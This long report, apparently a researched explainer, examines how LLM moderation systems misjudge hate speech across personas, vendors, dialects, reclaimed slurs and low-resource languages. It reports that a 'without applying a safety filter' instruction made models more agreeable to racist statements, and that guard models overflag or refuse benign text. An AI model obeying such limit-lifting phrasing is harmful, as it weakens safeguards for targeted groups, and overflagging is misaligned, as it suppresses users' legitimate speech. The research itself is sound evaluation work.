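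The target of the hate mattered more. With no persona, the models scored a random hateful post above a random harmless one 69 percent of the time when the hate targeted LGBTQ+ people and 57 percent of the time when it targeted women. Guessing would give 50 percent. Gemma 3 27B caught 96 percent of the hate against LGBTQ+ people and 59 percent of the hate against women. The larger models leaned left-libertarian on the questionnaire, but the researchers have not yet tested whether that lean predicts which groups a model protects. The evidence for the claim that a left-leaning model moderates in a left-leaning way therefore still comes mainly from Feng and colleagues' small experiment and from tests with assigned personas.

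Training also affects how much instructions can change a model's decisions. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that personas influenced uncensored models more than safety-trained ones. In *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025), the small model Gemma 3 4B tended to label political tweets offensive under every persona, including one meant to downplay offence.

When Debevc and colleagues told models to accept the premise of each questionnaire statement "without applying a safety filter", agreement with a statement of racial superiority rose by an average of 1.32 points on a scale from 0 to 3. A platform that adds a similar line to its moderation prompt to prevent refusals might get more verdicts but also make the model more lenient towards racist posts, though Debevc and colleagues didn't test this.

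### One set of sentences, seven systems

The last choice is the threshold, which only has meaning together with the scores a model tends to give. Fasching and Lelkes (2025) give the fullest comparison of both in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They generated more than 1.3 million English sentences and ran them through seven systems: two moderation endpoints, from OpenAI and the French company Mistral; four general LLMs (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3); and Perspective.

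Each hateful sentence joined "all" or "some" to one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, such as "are a plague on society". Most also had one of 70 endings, which ranged from mild hostility to explicit calls for violence. Every combination appeared once, which made 958,500 hateful sentences. (The paper lists 55 hostile phrases, but its total implies 54.) The other sentences were positive or neutral. The groups included races, religions, occupations and political camps, under neutral names and slurs. Each group appeared in the same hateful sentences, so any difference between two groups' scores could come only from their names.

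Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's endpoint, with GPT-4o at 0.57 and Mistral Large at 0.80. The systems came closest to agreeing about attacks based on sexual orientation, race and gender, and disagreed most about attacks on groups defined by education, class or a shared interest. These are the average scores that six of the systems gave to identical attacks on two groups.

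| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's endpoint | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.42 | 0.81 |

OpenAI's two products differ by more than 0.2 on Christians, so knowing the developer isn't enough to predict the score. The gap between the two columns isn't necessarily a fault, because many platforms' hate speech rules protect religion but not political camps, and OpenAI's endpoint may apply a similar rule.

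The thresholds differ too. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the pattern of verdicts that Mistral's endpoint flags sentences that score above 0.629 and OpenAI's flags those above about 0.40. Mistral's endpoint was still the most likely to call a sentence hateful, despite its higher threshold, because nearly all its scores were far above it. The general LLMs gave both a rating and a yes-or-no verdict, and their implied thresholds changed with the group targeted. Claude and GPT-4o flagged almost any sentence containing the worst slurs, whatever rating they gave it. Mistral Large's implied threshold was about 0.4 for Christians and more than 0.6 for slurs against Black people.

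The systems differed more on positive sentences. For praise without slurs, most averaged below 0.02, while Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged around 0.1. Mistral's endpoint scored praise of white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave the same praise 0.02 and 0.03. Mistral's endpoint also averaged above 0.1 for praise of blind people and of Republicans. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes a milder version of this in commercial moderation services, where naming a minority instead of a majority group usually raised the score of a harmless sentence. The effect disappeared when the sentence was hateful.

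Fasching and Lelkes also tested sentences that use slurs in praise, such as "All [slur] are great people." For slurs against Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, and those of OpenAI's endpoint from 0.018 to 0.142. Claude's scores evidently depended on the slur itself, and those of OpenAI's endpoint on the sentiment of the sentence. Either policy is defensible for an isolated sentence. A platform that chose between these systems on price would also be choosing its rule on slurs, perhaps without knowing it.

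The prompt's wording doesn't explain the disagreement. The researchers tested 1,000 sentences with ten prompts, some of which defined hate speech, and each general LLM's scores were highly consistent across prompts. But the study is a limited guide to enforcement, partly because the scores don't all measure the same thing. A mild insult might get 0.95 from a system that reports its confidence and 0.4 from one that rates severity, even if both would flag it. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, so its averages leave out some of the hardest cases. The main test also gave the models no platform policy, and its sentences are blunter than most real posts.

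The systems also date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models still differ even when they have a policy, as Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 did in the Bluesky tests. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* says Fasching and Lelkes are now comparing the systems with human judgments, which would help show which systems are wrong. The study can't show which training choice caused any of the differences, because the seven systems differ in all of those choices.

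### When platforms share a model

ECNL argues that most platforms adapt a foundation model (a large general model that others build on) instead of developing their own, so decisions made in training "cascade down" to all of them. A few developers would then set the limits of speech on many platforms. ECNL calls this an algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that all plant one crop. It expects the errors to affect marginalised groups and non-dominant languages most.

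Suppose a campaigner puts the same post on two platforms, each of which wrongly removes 1 percent of innocent posts. If their errors are independent, the chance of losing both copies is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If both platforms use the same model in the same way, it is one in 100. Real cases fall in between. If each platform's error rate is p and the correlation between their errors is r, then

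chance of losing both = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If p is 1 percent and r is 0.5, both platforms remove their copies about once in 200 times. Neither platform could detect this from its own figures, because each still removes 1 percent.

When two platforms share a model, the total number of wrongful removals stays the same, but more posts are removed from both platforms. For a million innocent posts that appear on both, there are 20,000 wrongful removals either way. If the platforms' errors are independent, those removals affect 19,900 different posts, nearly all of which stay up on one platform. With a shared model, they affect 10,000 posts, all removed from both platforms, so the users who wrote them can't turn to the other one.

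The theory comes mostly from hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when several decision-makers adopt one algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each used before. This result doesn't transfer neatly to moderation, because employers compete for the same applicants, whereas one platform can keep a post without taking anything from another. The concern that the same people lose everywhere does transfer. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested for this outcome on standard fairness datasets and found that sharing training data reliably made that outcome more common. Sharing foundation models had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted the model.

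Using different models may help less than it appears. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. In one simulation, 20 employers each picked an LLM at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if employers had chosen applicants at random, though some of those left out were presumably a poor fit for the job.

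Later studies in other fields also found that models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations probably overstate the models' shared bias, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

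None of these numbers can go into the formula as r. Most moderation verdicts have only two values, so two models that are both wrong about a post have made the same mistake. We need to know how often they are wrong about the same posts, and nobody has published that for the models platforms use. The evidence from moderation is more encouraging than the evidence from exams. Fasching and Lelkes's systems disagreed widely. When Feng and colleagues combined their politically different copies, balanced accuracy rose to 90.2 percent, from 88.8 percent for the best single copy. That couldn't have happened if all the copies had failed on the same posts.

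It is also unclear how many platforms share the same models. The Annenberg School quotes Fasching as saying that Facebook, Instagram and X don't make clear which models they use. Meta's reported move from Gemini to Muse Spark would reduce its overlap with other companies, but Facebook and Instagram could still make the same mistakes as each other. Smaller platforms can't afford to train their own models, so they have more reason to rent the same few.

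An advantage of shared models is that a shared error needs only one repair, provided that somebody notices it. If a model keeps reading campaign boasts as threats on 20 platforms, its developer can fix all 20 at once, while 20 separate models would need 20 investigations. But errors are harder to notice when platforms share a model, because they lose the clue that two different models give when one removes a post and the other keeps it.

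Platforms can also adapt a shared model with their own policies, examples and thresholds. The Bluesky tests show that this can change many verdicts. But the model limits what adaptation can change, and Gemma 3 4B's behaviour under its personas suggests that some trained behaviours persist.

The older system was not consistent either, because human reviewers disagree with one another. Models can disagree too. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) reports that models with equally good overall results can reach opposite verdicts on the same post, so whether the post stays up may depend on which model a platform chose. A single shared model would at least treat identical posts alike. But human inconsistency can help a user whose post was removed, because a second reviewer may see what the first one missed.

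ECNL wants platforms to keep using LLMs, but for sorting simple cases, explaining decisions, speeding up appeals and offering second opinions rather than for removing posts. It also favours smaller models built by the communities that use them. But a second opinion from the same model that removed a post would often repeat the original misreading.

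## Errors on dialect, reclaimed slurs and speech about identity

A model that misclassifies one post will probably misclassify others written the same way, so its mistakes repeatedly affect the same people. Researchers have studied this most closely for speakers of African American English, people who use reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the targeted group use to express pride or belonging), and people who write about their own identity.

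These errors come partly from how developers collect training examples. Abuse is rare among random posts, so developers often search for posts that contain slurs and insults, then pay people to label them. Suppose one slur appears in 1,000 training examples and labellers mark 800 of them as abusive. The model learns that the word is strong evidence of abuse. Suppose also that members of one community use the word in 10,000 posts a day, and 9,500 of those posts are friendly. A model that went by the word alone would remove all 10,000 posts, and 95 percent of those removals would be wrong.

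A model that removes posts because they contain a slur would also pass abuse that contains none. "I do hope your daughter gets home safely tonight, councillor" is politely worded but can be a threat, depending on who sends it. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that both errors happen because systems judge a message by its wording and not by what it does. They give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from an adult grooming a 13-year-old or from an older sibling planning a surprise present.

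If they are right, fixing one error can worsen the other. A platform that raises its threshold for removal to avoid wrongly removing dialect speakers' posts also removes less of the abuse aimed at those speakers. All three researchers have roles at a company that develops software for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in this diagnosis. They also concede that most of the evidence for one error comes from different groups of people than the evidence for the other.

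### The 2019 studies of African American English

African American English has its own grammar and vocabulary, and is common among African Americans but not limited to them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed that the Perspective tool gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent, but gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in the dialect, 95 percent.

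They then trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The classifier wrongly marked as offensive 46.3 percent of the tweets in African American English that the crowdworkers had not called offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of such tweets in English associated with white Americans. It also marked as harmless 7.9 percent of the hateful or offensive tweets in English associated with white Americans, compared with 1.1 percent of those in African American English.

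Even so, the classifier's overall accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94.3 percent compared with 87.5 percent. Those figures are compatible only if the crowdworkers had marked at least 87 percent of the tweets in the dialect as offensive, leaving few harmless tweets for the classifier to mislabel. Comparing only the two accuracy figures would suggest that the classifier favoured speakers of the dialect.

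The labels were also part of the problem. In a separate experiment, Sap and colleagues asked new groups of crowdworkers whether tweets could offend anyone. With no extra information, 42.5 percent of the ratings of tweets in African American English were a plain yes. The share fell to 33.1 percent when the instructions identified the dialect, and to 30.1 percent when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. If the original crowdworkers also mistook dialect for offensiveness, some of the tweets counted as correctly flagged were harmless too, and the 46.3 percent figure understates the problem.

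In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) tested whether racial bias was limited to one collection of tweets. They trained a simple classifier on each of five collections, then ran it on tweets by people whose language was strongly associated with either Black or white Americans. In nine of 11 comparisons, the classifiers put significantly more of the tweets from the Black-associated group into an abusive or otherwise negative category. One classifier labeled 17.3 percent of that group's tweets offensive, compared with 6.5 percent of tweets from the white-associated group.

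Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the two groups' tweets might really have differed in how often they were abusive. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the same word. One test used the spelling of the n-word common among Black speakers, which appeared about 15 times as often in the first group's tweets as in the second's. In most cases the gap shrank but did not disappear. Vocabulary explained part of the difference, and something else about the dialect, perhaps its grammar, explained some of the rest.

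### Whether language models have narrowed the gap

Five years later, *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) reported that most of the older tools were still biased against African American English in most settings, including transcripts of spoken interviews.

Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of LLMs in *Who Speaks Matters*. They took 3,000 sentences, 600 of them hateful, and had the small model Llama 3 8B rewrite each one in five dialects. They asked four models whether each version was hateful and counted how often the verdict changed. With African American features, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 20.0 percent of its verdicts and the newer GPT-4 Turbo changed 8.5 percent. The rates were slightly higher with British features, at 20.6 and 10.5 percent, so the overall rate mostly measures how easily an unusual style changes a model's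 verdict.

The direction of the changes is more informative about bias. When the models first judged a sentence harmless, they were more likely to label its African American or Jamaican version "hateful" than its other versions. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, the two stronger models, mostly kept their harmless verdicts. Most of the models also changed some verdicts from hateful to harmless, which would be misses on a platform.

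These numbers are hard to trust because a language model, Llama 3 8B, wrote the dialect versions. It rewrote a wish to shoot some children as a wish to give them "a good ol' fashioned British bashing", so a different verdict may reflect the change in meaning rather than the dialect. Its sentences in African American English read like caricature, and a moderation model might treat them as mockery of the dialect. The researchers also tried Llama Guard, but it refused too often for them to analyse its answers.

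Sabadin and colleagues tested more recent guard models on HateCheck, a public collection of short test cases. The hateful cases they used contain no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The harmless ones resemble hate speech because they mention a group, quote abuse to condemn it, swear for emphasis or use a reclaimed slur, as in "We fought hard for queer rights." These are the results in English.

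| System | Harmless look-alikes flagged | Implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, small (0.6B) | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger (8B) | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The three guard models, all released in 2025, missed far less of the politely worded hate, but their improvement on wrongful flags was less consistent. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged half as many harmless cases as the keyword list, while PolyGuard flagged more than the list did, partly because of its default threshold of 0.50. PolyGuard was still the best of the five at ranking, scoring a random hateful case above a random harmless one 87 percent of the time. Individual human annotators, judged on their yes-or-no labels, reached 99 percent on a comparable measure, although HateCheck's English version keeps only cases on which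 most annotators had agreed.

HateCheck also allows a rough comparison over time for reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues report that four systems tested in 2021 judged between 18 and 40 percent of the harmless reclaimed uses correctly. The small Qwen3Guard got 48 percent right and flagged the other 52 percent. Developers built the guard models to screen requests to chatbots, so this test was outside their intended purpose. The 2021 systems had almost no trouble with harmless swearing, which suggests that a model can learn harmless uses of a rude word if its training data contains enough of them.

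Other studies suggest that a gap may persist in LLMs because their training data contains little African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research estimating that the dialect makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major training collections, partly because automated quality and toxicity filters remove it. Developers have used Perspective to clean training text, so it may have reduced the amount of the dialect in the data used to train the LLMs that succeeded it.

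Preference training can add to the problem because it often relies on a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models were about 4 percent less accurate at predicting human preferences on African American English, and often gave it lower scores.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models were more likely to continue a text in standard English than in the dialect, even when everything before it was in the dialect. The effect was strongest for grammar such as "ain't nobody", so ignoring slurs wouldn't eliminate it. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), GPT-4o mini missed joy 3.5 to 4 times as often in tweets dense with the dialect as in general American English, and the best models tested more often mislabeled the dialect tweets as angry. A model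 that mistakes a joke for anger could plausibly also mistake it for a threat, but neither study tested moderation.

The gap has probably narrowed but not closed in larger models. None of these studies repeats the 2019 comparison on a model that a platform would run in late 2026. Doing so would require real posts in both dialects, labels from people who speak them, and the platform's policy in the prompt.

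### The audit of reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a harder test than dialect because the same sentence can be friendly or hateful depending on who wrote it. In November 2026, Chance and Chang published an audit of how eight LLM systems handle reclaimed slurs, with Perspective as a baseline. Four were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a Llama model trained on the WildChat conversations. The other four were built for moderation: OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard.

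The audit used 300 texts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here an anti-gay slur). About half came from Twitter and most of the rest from DynaHate, a research collection of hateful and harmless examples. The labels came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, for which Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators through professional networks in AI. Six or nine people labelled the texts for each slur. They had to assume that the author belonged to the group the slur targets and say whether the use was reclaimed. By majority vote, about 59 percent of the texts used the slur in a reclaimed way.

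Because the two labels are uneven, simple accuracy flatters a system. One that called every text reclaimed would be right 59 percent of the time without reading anything. Chance and Chang therefore also used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model labels half of the texts as reclaimed and agrees with the community on 60 percent of them. If it had assigned its labels at random, it would have agreed on 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 0.41, or 50 percent. Its kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.20. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means the model did worse than chance.

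Across the three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word. Nearly every system scored below zero on the n-word, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached 0.04. Systems built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose models. Perspective scored near the bottom, so the newer systems have improved on it somewhat.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of a slur and nearly every derogatory one. Llama Guard 3 classified almost all texts of both kinds as hate. Its published definition of hate covers content that demeans or dehumanises people. Friendly use of a slur within a group doesn't do that, so classifying it as hate contradicts the model's own definition.

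The low scores on the n-word are less conclusive than they look, because the annotators barely agreed on which uses were reclaimed. Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows for more than two judges. Alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The AI systems also scored highest on the b-word, where annotators agreed most, and lowest on the n-word, where they agreed least. An alpha near zero means that annotators agreed about as often as they would by chance, so their majority vote contains little information and even an excellent model would score near zero against it.

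WildGuard's result doesn't depend on those labels, because a system that flags almost everything isn't telling the two uses apart. Chance and colleagues also found that Perspective gave every text containing the n-word an "identity attack" score of at least 0.40, and this doesn't depend on the labels either. But the audit's ranking of communities, which has Black users served worst, depends partly on the least reliable labels in the collection.

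The models are also old, since GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 all date from 2024 and none of the leading models of 2026 were tested. Chance and Chang had to convert different kinds of output into one pair of labels, so "unsafe" from Llama Guard and "harmful request" from WildGuard both counted as "derogatory". WildGuard's developers designed it to judge requests to chatbots, not tweets.

### A prompt that seemed to help

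Chance and Chang also tested whether better instructions would fix the problem. To ShieldGemma's hate speech policy they added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. They measured the effect with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With the new sentence, ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Here, precision is the share of texts the model treated as reclaimed that were reclaimed, and recall is the share of all reclaimed texts that it recognised.

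The scores behind this result show that ShieldGemma had mostly become more lenient, though a platform might well have announced the result as a repair. These are the average changes in the model's estimated probability of a violation.

| Texts | Reclaimed uses | Derogatory uses |
|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| The n-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| The b-word | −0.02 | −0.05 |

A real repair would lower the scores of reclaimed texts and leave those of derogatory texts almost unchanged. Overall, the scores of reclaimed texts fell twice as far as those of derogatory texts, so the added sentence distinguished between them to some extent. But for the n-word the two fell almost equally, and for the b-word the scores of derogatory texts fell more. The platform could have achieved much the same by keeping the old prompt and raising its threshold from 0.50 to about 0.60. Either change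 would restore some friendly posts but also let through more attacks.

F1 rose anyway because most of the texts were reclaimed. A system that never flagged anything would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.74, which is higher than the repaired ShieldGemma's. To tell whether a new prompt improves a model's judgement, a platform needs to measure wrongful removals and misses separately, or compare the new prompt with a simple change of threshold.

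The general-purpose models and OpenAI's endpoint received a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. The longer prompt raised F1 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's endpoint. For Llama 3.1 and the WildChat model, more of the changed verdicts were wrong than right. The models used the definitions' wording in their explanations whichever verdict they reached. For the n-word, "reclamatory", a term from the longer prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a text was derogatory.

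The longer prompt also included an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the group, as the annotators had done. The original prompt did not mention the author, so the models and the annotators were answering different questions, and some of the later gains may have come from correcting that. A fairer experiment would have tested the definitions and the information about the author separately.

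### Gender-queer dialect

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, did ask about the author separately. They use "gender-queer" for anyone whose gender falls outside social norms, including transgender and non-binary people. They started with three million tweets by users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and chose posts that used a slur in a seemingly harmless way but that an existing classifier had rated highly toxic. They replaced the slur with a blank to make 109 templates, such as a wish for another "[slur] coworker", and filled the blanks with eight slurs.

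Six gender-queer annotators judged whether each text would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and again if the author did not. They also marked texts that themselves suggested the author belonged to the group. Five language models then rated the texts for harm. On the marked texts, no model achieved an F1 above 0.24, their worst performance in the study.

*Flagged for Being Queer*, an account from the researchers' university, describes this result as models being "right less than 24% of the time" (Cohen, 2024), but F1 does not measure how often a model is right. If a model is looking for harmful texts and only five of 100 are harmful, flagging four of those five and 25 of the 95 harmless ones gives it a precision of 14 percent, a recall of 80 percent and an F1 of 0.24. It is still right about 74 of the 100 texts. The failure is serious, though, because 25 of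 its 29 flags are wrong.

The researchers picked texts that had already fooled one classifier, so their results apply to hard cases and don't measure how often models misjudge gender-queer users' ordinary posts. An earlier study by Dorn, which covered more typical posts, found that tweets from non-binary users tended to get higher toxicity scores. Dorn told Cohen that the less represented a gender group was, the higher its scores were.

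Dorn and colleagues also told the models the author's identity and asked them to reason step by step before answering, but this brought only limited improvement. The models also did poorly on texts that already hinted at the author's identity, which suggests that they failed to use the hint, perhaps because words that signal membership of a group also appear often in abuse of it.

### Text about identity

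The same problem can affect posts that contain no slurs or dialect. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) tested moderation services from Jigsaw (Perspective), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and OctoAI, which offered Llama Guard. They used seven collections of text, from short online comments to material about films and television, and tagged text related to nine groups: women, men, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people, white people, non-white people and disabled people.

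They considered only text that should have passed, and calculated a ratio for each group:

speech suppression = share of the group's acceptable text flagged / share of all acceptable text flagged

If a service wrongly flags 2 percent of all acceptable text and 5 percent of acceptable text about disability, its ratio for disability is 2.5. A ratio above 1 means the service wrongly flags acceptable text about a group more often than acceptable text in general. The ratio was above 1 for seven of the nine groups, with slight variation between services. The exceptions were straight people and Christians.

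Men and white people were among the seven groups, so bias against minorities is not the whole explanation. Naming any group seems to raise the risk, probably because people who write abuse also name groups. The services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about LGBT people as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful. Loosening only the hate speech rule would therefore do little for a disabled user whose posts keep being flagged as self-harm.

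The ratio has two weaknesses. First, the overall rate in its denominator includes the group's own text, which hides part of the difference when the group is large. If half of all acceptable text concerns women, and a service wrongly flags 3 percent of that half and 1 percent of the rest, the overall rate is 2 percent and the ratio is 1.5, even though the service is three times as likely to flag text about women. Second, a service that flagged everything would score 1 for every group and so appear perfectly fair. WildGuard would do well by this measure on reclaimed slurs, so reports of the ratio should include the underlying error rates. Proebsting and colleagues deliberately left out misses, so their results can't show whether a service that is lenient towards a group's own writing also leaves up abuse against that group.

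### Whether the model should know who is speaking

Slurs would be much easier to moderate if the model's input included the author's group. Suppose that members of the group a slur targets use it harmlessly 95 percent of the time, outsiders do so 20 percent of the time, and each write half of the posts containing it. A platform that goes by the word alone makes the fewest errors by leaving every post up, and is wrong on 42.5 percent of them. If it knows the author's group, it can leave up the members' posts and remove the outsiders', which lowers the error rate to 12.5 percent.

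Existing tools already work as if an assumption about the author were built in. Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether they would want each text reported as hate speech if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and whether they would if the author did not. They compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.14 when annotators imagined an outsider and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author, so Perspective in effect scored everyone's use of the word as an outsider's. For the f-word, its scores were equally far from both sets of answers.

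Some LLMs can take the speaker's identity into account. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* describes experiments in which models used a hate speech policy to judge simulated posts that varied in the slur and the user's demographics. The larger models' judgements were close to those of 1,854 people, although biases linked to particular words and groups remained. An earlier version of the research, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, reports that GPT-4o recognised the norm that members of a group may use a slur that outsiders may not.

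In other experiments, information about identity made models' verdicts worse. *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) tested four open models on identical remarks attributed to people of different races. The models were far more likely to call a remark "very offensive" when the text attributed it to a Black person. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) reports a bias in a different direction. Models judged the speaker malicious 73.1 percent of the time when a white speaker told a Black listener a joke about Chinese people, and 44.3 percent of the time when a Black speaker told a white listener the same joke.

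These results are consistent because the speaker's identity matters for some posts and not for others. When Malik and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo that an African American person had said a sentence, it changed only 2.3 percent of its verdicts. They count such changes as faults, which is reasonable for most sentences. But a model that never changed its verdict on a reclaimed slur would be ignoring the speaker's identity, the one fact that many annotators relied on. A platform that gives its model information about the author therefore has to write down when that information should affect a verdict, and test that the model ignores it in all other cases.

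The platform also has to find out which users belong to a group. Suppose it has a million users, 5 percent of them are members, and it infers membership from their posts with software that is right 90 percent of the time for members and non-members alike. The software would correctly label 45,000 members and wrongly label 95,000 other people, so about two-thirds of those labeled would not belong to the group. For the 45,000 members, the platform would hold a record of their sexuality or ethnicity that they may never have disclosed, and that a hacker, an employer or a hostile government could misuse. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities for this reason, and describe it as support for surveillance.

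A moderation system that relies on what users say about themselves doesn't have to guess their identity, but a troll can put a rainbow flag in a profile too. Disclosure can also backfire. One person Chance and colleagues interviewed said that Facebook had removed their Marketplace account because their profile contained the word "trans". Users who live where being gay is dangerous can't safely disclose it, so they would get the least accurate moderation.

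A speaker's membership in the targeted group does not settle every case either. A trans person whom Chance and colleagues interviewed said they did not reclaim the f-word because they thought it belonged to gay men who are not trans. Members of a group can also use a slur to insult each other, and a rule that always excused them would leave the victims unprotected.

Platforms could first make better use of the text of the post. Dorn and colleagues' annotators could often tell from the text alone that the writer probably belonged to the group. A model could learn to make the same inference for a single verdict without storing anything about the user, but the platform would have to make sure that neither its logs nor the model's written reasons retained the inference.

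Some platforms let readers choose what to filter, which leaves the person posting no say. But as a participant in earlier research objected, a switch that hides every post containing the n-word also hides Black users' friendly uses of it from everyone who turns it on.

Chance and Chang would automate decisions only under rules where the speaker's identity doesn't matter, and send the other cases to people. This requires reviewers who know the communities concerned, but platforms are cutting their review teams. Chance and colleagues' annotators belonged to those communities and still disagreed about most of the posts, so human review would not produce a single right answer either.

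## Errors across languages and in armed conflicts

People who write in an English dialect are at least using the language that models are trained on most. English accounts for 63.7 percent of websites, although only 16 percent of people speak it, according to figures cited in *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025). Their study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, covers moderation in Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua (a group of Indigenous languages in the Andes). Researchers call these languages low-resource because good training data for them is scarce, even though Tamil and Kiswahili have about 80 million speakers each.

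### Why accuracy falls

Much of the non-English text that developers collect from the web contains errors because it was machine-translated or scanned from images. People also mix languages within a post, often their own with English, French or Spanish. Quechua has few fixed spelling rules, so the same word can be spelled several ways even within one dialect, and a model that has learned one spelling may not recognise the others.

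More training text would not fix every error. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 AI experts who work on the same four languages, and examines systemic problems in how companies build moderation tools as well as the shortage of data. One of these problems is the rules that moderators apply. Former Quechua moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they worked from a policy translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some Quechua insults had no Spanish equivalent, so the moderators found no rule to apply and left harmful posts up. Tamil users said platforms ignored caste-based harassment because the American rules did not mention caste. An LLM that followed those rules perfectly would miss the same posts.

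The moderators who could catch such errors often review posts in a dialect that isn't their own. Companies gave Tunisian moderators posts from the Gulf, and Kenyans handled most of the Kiswahili posts from Tanzania. In the Tamil study, moderators reviewed posts that had been machine-translated into English and were not told the original language. A translation can keep every word of "We're coming for every last one of you on Thursday" but lose its idiomatic meaning. If a company trains or tests a model on such verdicts, the model can score well by repeating the reviewers' misreadings.

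A post's language doesn't always determine which rule applies. TikTok allowed Kenyan users to post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed the same content from Tanzanian users. Moderators said they often forgot which rule applied in which country. An LLM could do better than people here, because software can put the right country's rule in the prompt every time.

Developers also have few good multilingual tests. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a guard model, calls the scarcity of multilingual benchmarks a major limitation and reports using machine translations of its own English tests. Translated tests show whether a model understands English insults in another language, but they contain few insults that originated in that language. Research on using LLMs to grade other systems has a similar gap. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings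 and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that low-resource languages made up at least half of the languages tested in only eight of 33 papers, and that six of those eight focused mainly on South Asia.

### Coverage and accuracy

Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online. That is a share of people, not of languages, so a person who speaks both Quechua and Spanish is included as long as the systems accept Spanish. Meta also says the systems understand regional code words, slang and emoji meanings, but its announcement gives no accuracy figure for any language.

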